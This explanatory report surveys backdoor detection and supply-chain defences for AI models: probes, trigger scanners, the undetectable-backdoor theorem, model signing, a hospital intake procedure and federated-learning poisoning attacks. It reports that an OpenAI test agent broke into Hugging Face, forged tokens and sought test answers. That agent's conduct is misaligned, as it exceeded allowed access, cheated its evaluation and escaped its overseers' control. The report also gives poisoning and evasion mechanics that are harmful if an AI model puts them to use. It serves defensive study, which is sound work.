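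Activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce as they process an input. A backdoor may leave a recognisable pattern in them when it becomes active, even if the output looks harmless. The simplest detector, a linear probe, calculates

**score = v · h**

where h is the list of activations and v is a direction that separates good from bad behaviour. To find v, the defender runs the model on contrasting examples and compares the activations.

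Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tests this method on the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The contrasting examples were very general. In one pair, the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build the probe, but the probe still predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.

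A probe with an AUROC of 99 per cent can have a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent. If the scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC, set to catch 95 per cent of the bad cases, would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of the good ones.

The bigger problem for a buyer is that the probe detects a backdoor only while an input is triggering it. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the same pattern may not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

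Activations can help an investigator who already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics: Where Do Backdoors Hide?* (2026), researchers at the French computing institute Inria used them to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with one billion and eight billion weights. The triggers made the models switch from English to French or German. But the internal features that recognised the trigger did not always control the switch, so disabling the part of a model that responds to a trigger may leave the backdoor working.

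### Classifying weights

A defender can also look for statistical differences between the weights of clean and poisoned models:

1. Collect or train many models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a shorter list of measurements, such as the average size and spread of the numbers in each layer.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these measurements.
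4. Apply the classifier to the suspect model.

The last step is fast because it does not run the suspect model on any inputs. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models for which the defender had a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. For example, a backdoor that noticeably changes 10,000 weights affects 1 per cent of a network with a million weights, but only 0.0001 per cent of one with ten billion.

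A company that trains hundreds of small image classifiers can easily poison some of them to use as reference models, but doing this for a large language model would cost far more. The detector might also miss a backdoor unlike the ones it learned from. TrojAI's teams had to work hard to adapt their detectors from one type of AI to another, such as from images to text.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security crisis. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs. Attackers can also use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger, so defenders have no fixed phrase to search for.

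### Searching a language model for memorised triggers

Less than two weeks after the date of the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner uses this to narrow down the search:

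1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different generation settings to get a variety of outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in them.
3. It scores phrases from this recurring text by how much they affect the model, and keeps the ten best.
4. It puts each of these phrases before a set of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change enough to indicate a backdoor.

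The score in the third step combines three measurements:

**L(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)**

Here x is the candidate phrase, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed numbers that weight the three terms. A measures how much attention the model pays to the phrase when it processes the question that follows. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the question, so A is low. H measures the randomness of the answer, which drops when the trigger forces a particular response. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when the phrase is present. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner looks for the phrases with the lowest L.

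The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, which has 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones:

| Models tested | Flagged as backdoored | Rate |
|---|---|---|
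| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 88 per cent detected |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 5 of 6 | 83 per cent detected |
| Clean models | 0 of 13 | No false alarms |

These are good results, but the test was narrow. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and none of the models had more than 14 billion weights. The 41 models in the first row all had the same type of backdoor, which is unusually easy to recognise because it always produces the same answer. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. A hub with millions of models would need a much lower rate than this test can confirm.

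The researchers also ran two rival scanners on some of the models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output. ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. In this test, the researchers gave ICLScan information about what the real backdoor did.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
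|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 per cent | 0 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 per cent | 33 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 per cent | 42 per cent | 83 per cent |

Both rivals did worse than their developers had reported. But Microsoft's researchers chose the test, and BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

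Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search for candidate phrases, but less so of the final check, which measured the similarity of answers for one type of backdoor and the number of security flaws in code for the other. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice, for example, might pass both checks. The researchers suggest others could add more checks, but a defender would first have to think of the behaviour to check for.

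The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single generation setting and short outputs, so it did not fully test Microsoft's scanner. Still, a backdoor that responds to a topic may have no recurring phrase for the scanner to find.

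Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

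### How published defences perform when others test them

Developers usually choose the tests for their own defences, which can make the results look better than they would on other tests. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain small, fairly simple images. About 20 per cent of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a more realistic collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes. Only 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

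The researchers then tested 16 defences themselves in more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks, four model architectures and three image datasets. Most of these defences filter the training data, change the training or repair the finished model, so the results mainly show how well they prevent or remove backdoors. Performance depended heavily on the conditions:

- **Dataset:** PDB, a defence used during training, kept accuracy at about 99 per cent on MNIST and reduced the attack success rate to below 10 per cent. On ImageNet-1K it failed completely. Metasift, which filters training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, with accuracy of 66 to 80 per cent and an attack success rate of at most 1 per cent. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of intermediate difficulty, it left models with an average accuracy of only about 12 per cent.
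- **Architecture:** On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7 per cent in DenseNet-121, but only to about 51 per cent in the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- **Attack:** Two defences reduced the success rate of simple, localised triggers on CIFAR-100 to 1 per cent or less, while keeping accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent. Against Narcissus, the defences that lowered the success rate most also reduced accuracy to single digits.

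Some defences damaged models that had no backdoor. AIBD, for example, reduced the average accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 models to 3.6 per cent. Results also varied between identical experiments. When the researchers repeated one test ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

The study covered only images, and the researchers used each defence's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they would after careful tuning. But a buyer who does not know what backdoor to expect cannot tune a defence against it. Metasift's results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K show that a buyer cannot assume a defence that did well on one task will work on another.

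### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical scanner could detect certain backdoors. Their proof covers classifiers that choose between two answers. With a secret key, the attacker can change almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector D,

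**|Pr[D flags h̃] − Pr[D flags h]| is negligible**

"Efficient" means the detector's running time does not grow too quickly with the size of the model. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the problem gets larger. An efficient detector that caught 90 per cent of these backdoors would therefore also flag about 90 per cent of clean models.

The researchers proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the detector can see. In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a small component that checks every input for a valid digital signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. This works for any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures are possible, which most of modern cryptography assumes.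 Someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component but could not find an input that activates it. Trigger reconstruction would therefore fail even if the defender knew the model had a backdoor.

In the white-box version, the detector sees everything, including the weights and training data. The main proof covers a simple network with one hidden layer, which calculates

**h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))**

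In honest training, the numbers in each gᵢ are random. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but make every gᵢ · k very close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. The total therefore changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices, or regular grids of points, that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The researchers also proved a similar result for another simple network, based on a different assumption. In the first network, however, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

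### What the theorem does not say

The theorem shows that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor in certain kinds of model, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. A modern language model has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

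The attacks in the previous section used training examples or direct edits instead. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result for those that plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training process learned the rule for the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights supported this.

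This is of limited help to someone checking a downloaded model, because they do not have 500 examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule from such examples, and does not show how to get them or detect a backdoor without them. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, but someone who publishes their own model on a hub can do both.

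An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues describe weakening one without finding it by running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who expects this defence can prepare a larger change. Fine-tuning is less dependable, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged, as the researchers proved.

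### What a clean scan entitles a user to believe

A clean scan makes some backdoors less likely. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. In its published test, the scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models, or about 13 per cent, and raised no false alarms. If it performed equally well on this model, the chance of a backdoor would fall to

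**0.01 × 0.13 / (0.01 × 0.13 + 0.99) ≈ 0.13 per cent**

This reduction is useful, but it holds only if any backdoor would resemble those in the test. If there were a 50 per cent chance that a backdoor was of a kind the scanner never detects, the overall miss rate would be about 56 per cent, and a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor only to about 0.57 per cent. For a backdoor built to the standard of the white-box theorem, a clean result would not change the chance.

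A clean scan therefore means only that the scanner found no sign of the kinds of backdoor it can detect, in a model similar to those it was tested on. Before relying on that result, a user needs to know which triggers, behaviours and model sizes the tests covered, and how many clean models they included. A clean scan is not a good reason to give a model from an unknown publisher access to passwords or let it run commands without approval.

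## What do signatures, provenance records and intake checks prove about a model?

Scanners look for harm inside a model. Signatures and provenance records instead give evidence of where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Four kinds of record are in use, and each supports a narrower claim than people often assume:

| Record | What a successful check supports | What may still be wrong |
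|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one that someone hashed | The original file may be malicious, or the hash may come from the attacker |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved these exact files | The signer may be dishonest or mistaken, or a thief may have the key |
| Signed build record | A named system reports that it made the files from the listed inputs | The inputs may contain poison, or an intruder may control the system |
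| AI bill of materials | The issuer lists these models, datasets and software as components | The list may be incomplete, or a listed component may be harmful |

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one weight gives a completely different one. An attacker trying altered files at random would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to match a given hash, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

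A hash is only useful if the user got it from somewhere the attacker could not change. If a hub shows a file and its hash on the same page, someone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

A model usually consists of several files, so one hash of the weights is not enough. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution, a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the repository. If an attacker changes one line of the chat template, its hash no longer matches the manifest. The user's software must also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, or an attacker could add a malicious file without changing the others.

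### Digital signatures

To sign a model, the publisher needs a pair of keys: a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which they give to everyone. With H as the hash function, signing and checking work as follows:

**σ = Sign(private key, H(manifest))**

**Verify(public key, H(manifest), σ) = valid or invalid**

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The manifest contains the hash of every file, so one signature on it covers the whole model.

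The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format works with models of any format or size. The signature is stored in a separate file, so a publisher can add one without repackaging the model. It can cover configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (which split text into tokens) as well as weights.

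The user still has to connect the public key to a real person or company, and OMS allows several ways to do this. A company can use certificates from its own internal authority or publish a key. It can also use Sigstore, a free signing service that ties a signature to an online account, so the publisher doesn't have to look after a long-lived key. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, but anyone can create one in any name, so they prove little about who signed the model unless the user got the certificate from a source they trust.

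When users check a Sigstore signature, they specify which account they expect and which service vouches for it. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the files validly with their own account, so the check would have exposed the fake only if the user required OpenAI's account.

A signature also does not show that the training was free of poisoning. Maruseac and colleagues claim only that recipients can verify who published a model and that nobody has tampered with it since. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned web documents and signs the result, the backdoored model will still pass verification. The owner of the Mir2k models, who turned them malicious through an update, could have signed both the harmless and malicious versions.

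### Build records and bills of materials

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean proposes combining signatures with a bill of materials and a provenance record, which describes how the model was built. The provenance record would use the format of SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains. All three can use the same kind of signed file, so one tool could check them together.

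A build record for a model might list the version of the training code, the hashes of the datasets, the base model and the training settings. The record is more convincing if the training platform writes and signs it automatically, because a developer who wants to hide a step would also have to compromise the platform. An accurate record of PoisonGPT would have shown that someone edited GPT-J-6B after training. But a record of a model trained on poisoned web pages would look normal, because the hash of a poisoned dataset looks like any other hash.

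People can write a bill of materials by hand, and nothing forces them to include everything. A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a company learns that an adapter steals access keys, it can search its bills of materials for every system that contains the adapter. But if an upstream publisher merged the adapter into a model without recording it, the search will miss that model.

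### Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

Users who rely on a build record must still trust whoever ran the training. For ordinary software, a sceptic can compile the same source code again and compare the hashes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists such reproducible builds among the defences against tampering with models. But retraining a model rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order.

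Jia, Yaghini and colleagues worked around this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with a record of which data came next. A verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts each one if

**‖w′ − w‖ ≤ δ**

where w is the saved set of weights at the end of the interval, w′ is the verifier's result and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

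The storage and computation needed grow with the size of the model and the number of intervals. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 saved copies need 14 terabytes. Repeating ten of the 1,000 intervals takes about 1 per cent of the original training computation, but if the developer cheated in only one interval, ten random checks have a 1 per cent chance of including it. Jia and colleagues therefore check the intervals with the largest changes first. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that an attacker could exploit the tolerance to forge a valid record with less work than honest training takes.

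Zero-knowledge proofs give a stronger guarantee by letting a developer prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset without revealing either. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system and tests it on an image classifier with ten million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and language models are typically much larger than this classifier.

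Even a perfect proof that took little compute would show only that the developer followed the stated procedure on the stated data. It would rule out a secret edit like the one in PoisonGPT, but it would not rule out poisoned data unless someone also examined the data.

### How far signing has spread

NVIDIA has probably gone further than any other company in signing its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. NVIDIA employees helped write the OMS specification, which was formally released three months later.

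Sources differ on how far Kaggle, Google's hub, has adopted OMS. OpenSSF says OMS is integrated into both NGC and Kaggle, but also calls its work with Kaggle an experiment in making signing easier for publishers. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, wrote that Google was prototyping it on Kaggle. None of these accounts shows that most models on Kaggle are signed.

OpenSSF's examples of hubs that have integrated OMS do not include Hugging Face, where most of the known attacks took place. A publisher can still upload a signature file alongside a model, but users have to find and check it themselves. OpenSSF says in another article that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to produce.

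Standards are also still developing. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources, hardware and other details to the signature format. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, still listed further standardisation as future work in its paper on signing. Three months later, Natanzi and Tang called the integrity of model files an open problem. For now, a company that accepted only signed models would have to do without many popular ones.

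### Why verification should not depend on the hub

A user who relies on a hub for hashes, account names and scan results also relies on the hub's security. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also said that it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

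Hugging Face's statement about its packages is stronger than its statement about models. The published packages and images matched their expected hashes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). For models, the company at first reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It went further on 27 July in its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests it was taking, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

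So the published models were probably unaltered, but the agent had gained more access than it used. noze reports that the agent gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change to see how the automated build system would react. Investigators found no unauthorised changes to the code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that even if no altered software shipped, the intruder may still have been able to alter it.

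Hugging Face believes the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, so the agent had little reason to poison models. An intruder with a different aim might have tried to use the same access to poison them. Someone who controls a hub's software may be able to control what it sends to users, even though permission to change the hub's source code does not include permission to change users' models.

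A publisher's signature still works in that situation if the private key has never been on the hub and the user got the public key elsewhere. An intruder could replace the model and its displayed hash, but could not sign the replacement with the publisher's key. But they could delete the signature, so users should treat a missing signature on a model that used to have one as a failed check. Even without signatures, a company that had recorded its models' hashes before the attack began on 9 July could have downloaded the same versions afterwards and checked them against those hashes, without waiting for Hugging Face to investigate.

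In the same breach, according to noze, the agent found a key that Hugging Face used to sign internal identity tokens, and could then make valid tokens of its own. Similarly, an attacker who stole a publisher's model-signing key could give poisoned models valid signatures. Publishers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key.

When the timeline came out, noze pointed out that it was the victim's own account and that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. It also arranged for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, but that assessment did not cover the state of the hub's files.

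### One intake decision from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise referral letters, and one of its engineers finds a suitable model on Hugging Face. She could take it through the following steps:

1. She confirms the publisher by following the link from the developer's own website and noting the exact account name. A lookalike such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter would fail this check. An attacker who had broken into the developer's real account would pass it.

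2. She pins the exact revision, using the identifier that the hub gives to each version of a repository. The hospital's software will then ignore later updates, including malicious ones. It will also be safe from someone who re-registers the account name, because the new repository will not contain that revision. But the pinned revision could already be malicious, so she chooses one that is two months old, which gives other people time to have found problems.

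3. The developer has signed the model, so she verifies the signature against the identity named on the developer's website. This would expose files that an intruder had replaced on the hub, but not a backdoor that was there when the developer signed. If there were no signature, she could compare the hashes with a list on the developer's website. If there were no list either, she could only record the hashes herself, which would reveal later changes but not earlier ones.

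4. The repository offers the weights as both pickle and safetensors files, and she takes the safetensors version. This rules out code hidden in a pickle file. It does nothing about a malicious template or harmful weights. If only pickle files were available, she could convert them on an isolated machine, but the converted file would have a different hash and the developer's signature would no longer cover it. She would therefore have to verify the signature before converting.

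5. She reads the chat template and any code in the repository, and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. In the template she finds a condition that the developer's documentation does not explain. It may be harmless, but she replaces the template with the simpler one from the documentation. This would stop an attack like the one in the malicious GGUF models, although no amount of reading would reveal a backdoor in the weights.

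6. She loads the model on an isolated machine with no real passwords or patient data and no internet connection, and tests it on 2,000 invented letters. Malware that runs on loading would find nothing to steal there, and a model that often leaves out allergies would fail the test. A rare trigger would probably escape notice.

7. She stores the approved files on an internal server, signs a manifest of them with the hospital's own key, and sets up the production machines to load models only from there. Changes on the hub can then no longer reach the hospital, but neither can warnings. If Hugging Face removes the model as malicious, the internal copy will keep running until someone notices, so she adds the model to the hospital's bill of materials and makes a colleague responsible for following security reports about it.

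8. In use, the model has no internet access and no tools, because summarising a letter requires neither. A hidden backdoor could not send patient data to an attacker or run commands. It could still write a misleading summary, so a clinician has to check each summary against the letter.

The engineer approves this revision with her replacement template, for summarising letters only. A month later, another department asks to connect the same model to the hospital's email to answer referrals automatically. The earlier approval does not cover this use because, although the files have not changed, a backdoor that could only distort a summary before could now send patient records to a stranger. The hospital could refuse the request, or limit the model to drafting replies and have a member of staff send each one.

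The first five steps take little effort compared with the damage from an infected server, and would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter and the fake Qwen2 models. The last step matters most for backdoors in the weights, because it limits the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

Government security agencies recommend much the same steps. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has changed it. They also recommend inspecting an imported model in a secure development area before running it in the main network, and archiving a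 hash of every release where nobody can tamper with it, which would help after a breach like the one in July.

*AI Data Security* (2025), from most of the same agencies, similarly recommends tracking where training data came from, checking its integrity with hashes and signing trusted versions. Companies are not legally required to follow these documents.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Under Article 15, this must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components used in training (model poisoning). The model poisoning provision clearly applies to a company that fine-tunes a poisoned download. It applies less clearly to a company that uses the download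 unchanged, although the same paragraph also mentions model flaws.

Article 15 does not require signatures, bills of materials or any other particular technique, so a provider must decide which measures are appropriate and be able to defend that choice. Article 15 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment became law on 27 July, and the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

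## How can one participant poison a model trained by many?

A federated server builds its model from the updates that clients send, so it cannot screen a finished model before adopting it. A malicious client can make its update harmful by training on bad data or by altering the update directly. The attacker may aim to ruin the model for everyone or to plant a backdoor in a model that otherwise works.

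### Poisoned data and altered updates

In data poisoning, the client runs the normal training program on corrupted examples. The simplest method is label flipping. A factory helping to train a defect detector might label its photographs of cracked parts as sound. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes targeted flipping, which relabels examples as one chosen class, from random flipping. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds examples containing a trigger, as in BadNets.

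In update poisoning, the attacker also controls the training program. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) assume a client that can choose its examples, relabel them and replace the loss function, as long as it returns an update of the right shape. Such a client can also multiply the update by any number before sending it.

| Aim | By poisoning data | By altering the update |
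|---|---|---|
| Make the whole model worse | Shuffle the labels at random | Reverse an honest update and enlarge it |
| Plant a backdoor | Train on triggered examples with the attacker's label | Train a backdoored model and enlarge the difference from the current one |

Data poisoning requires less access than update poisoning. Someone who can edit a hospital's records can poison its update without touching its software. Liu and colleagues consider data poisoning far more practical, although they were proposing a data-poisoning attack of their own. However, it puts the attacker at a disadvantage because the normal training program keeps the update to an ordinary size.

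An attack that degrades the whole model is easy to notice. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and nine honest ones all send the same update u. If the tenth sends −9u, the updates average to zero and the model stops learning. A larger reversed update makes the model worse, and the operator will see its accuracy fall. Backdoors avoid this drop, and so do some targeted attacks without a trigger, such as making a language model refuse questions about one topic.

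### Why the server cannot check the training data

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server can neither see nor control the clients' data. The server could ask each client to describe its data, but a dishonest client would lie.

An update is poor evidence of the data used to produce it. It combines the effects of every example and every training step, so very different datasets can produce similar updates. Updates are also very large. In the *FedGraph* experiments (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each update contained 16.8 million numbers, even though clients trained only a small adapter for a language model.

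Honest updates also vary with the clients' data, so an unusual update can come from an honest client. Researchers simulate this variation by splitting a dataset unevenly among clients, usually with a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's concentration parameter controls how uneven the split is. At 0.1, many clients hold mostly one or two classes, while at 100 they all have nearly the same mix.

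### Model replacement

Plain averaging lets one client choose almost the entire result. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, the current weights are wₜ, the attacker sends δ, and the other nine updates add up to H. The server calculates

**wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (δ + H) / 10**

The attacker wants the new model to be w\*, a backdoored version of the current model that they have trained at home. Setting wₜ₊₁ equal to w\* and solving for δ gives

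**δ = 10 · (w\* − wₜ) − H**

The attacker does not know H, because the other clients send their updates only to the server. But if the honest updates nearly cancel out, H is small and the attacker can ignore it. They send ten times the difference between their model and the current one, the server divides it by ten, and the result is

**wₜ₊₁ = w\* + H / 10**

To move a single weight from 0.50 to 0.80, the attacker sends +3.0. If the honest updates add up to +0.02, the new weight is 0.802. Early in training, honest clients are more likely to push the weight in the same direction. If each of the nine honest clients sent −0.10, the weight would move only to 0.71. The attack therefore works best late in training, when the model has nearly stopped changing.

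This is known as model replacement, which Herath and colleagues trace to *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2020). Ten is the right multiplier only for ten equally weighted clients. In general, the multiplier is one divided by the attacker's share of the total weight. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the attacker can raise that share by lying about the number. For example, if ten clients have 100 examples each, each has a 10 per cent share. If the attacker claims 8,100 examples, their share rises to 90 per cent and they need a multiplier of only 1.11.

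An update ten times the normal size is easy to spot, and a server can block this attack by limiting the size of updates. The attacker can then work more slowly. If the honest updates cancel out and the attacker sends just w\* − wₜ each time, the model covers a tenth of the remaining distance to w\* per round, or 88 per cent of the original distance in 20 rounds. In practice, the honest clients' updates will pull the model back somewhat.

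Another option is to train the malicious model so that it stays close to the current one:

**loss = clean loss + λ · backdoor loss + μ · ‖w − wₜ‖²**

The last term penalises distance from wₜ, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Herath and colleagues used a similar penalty in an attack called SABLE, along with a term that makes the model process clean and triggered images differently. They also replaced the usual coloured patch with a natural trigger. To attack a hair-colour classifier, they used an image editor to add sunglasses to the attackers' photographs, so someone could later activate the backdoor by wearing sunglasses in front of the camera. They report that the attack worked when 10 to 20 per cent of clients were malicious and the data was unevenly distributed, both with plain averaging and with several defensive rules.

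### Coordinated and fake clients

Several malicious clients can share the work. If m of the ten clients are malicious and all want the same w\*, each needs to send only

**δ = (10 / m) · (w\* − wₜ)**

Four attackers therefore need a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 10, and each of their updates looks less abnormal.

Attackers can reduce the size further by planning their updates together. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5 and add up to (6, 0). The two attackers can produce the same sum by each sending (3, 0), which has length 3. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a published attack that shrinks updates in this way, and another that rotates and scales them to get past one particular defence. Attackers who adjust their updates every round need a private channel and have to take part at the same time, so it is simpler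 to agree on a trigger beforehand and then act separately.

But coordination can also make attackers easier to detect. Chen and colleagues found that updates from malicious clients with the same backdoor resembled each other more than honest clients' updates did.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many fake clients. This is easiest when anyone can join, for example through a phone app. A federation of hospitals usually knows its members, so an equivalent attack there would need several institutions to collude. Fake clients need no real data, because the server doesn't see clients' data. If an attacker adds 25 fake clients to 100 honest ones, they control 20 per cent of the total.

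Creating fake clients also raises an attacker's chance of being selected. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker who controls one client has a 10 per cent chance of taking part, while an attacker who controls four has a 35 per cent chance of having at least one picked.

### Splitting a trigger between clients

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). The trigger is a pattern of several pieces, such as four short bars in the corner of an image, and each malicious client trains on only one piece. The finished model responds to the complete pattern, even though no client trained on all of it. Xie and colleagues reported that the attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than when one attacker used the full trigger. Researchers have since used DBA widely to test defences.

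Lian and colleagues noticed a flaw in this comparison. DBA splits the trigger, but it also uses four attackers instead of one, who together send more poisoned updates. The improvement might come entirely from the extra attackers. The researchers reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors, and none had compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same number of attackers.

They therefore made this comparison themselves as part of a set of 875 training runs:

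- **One attacker:** a single malicious client uses the full trigger.
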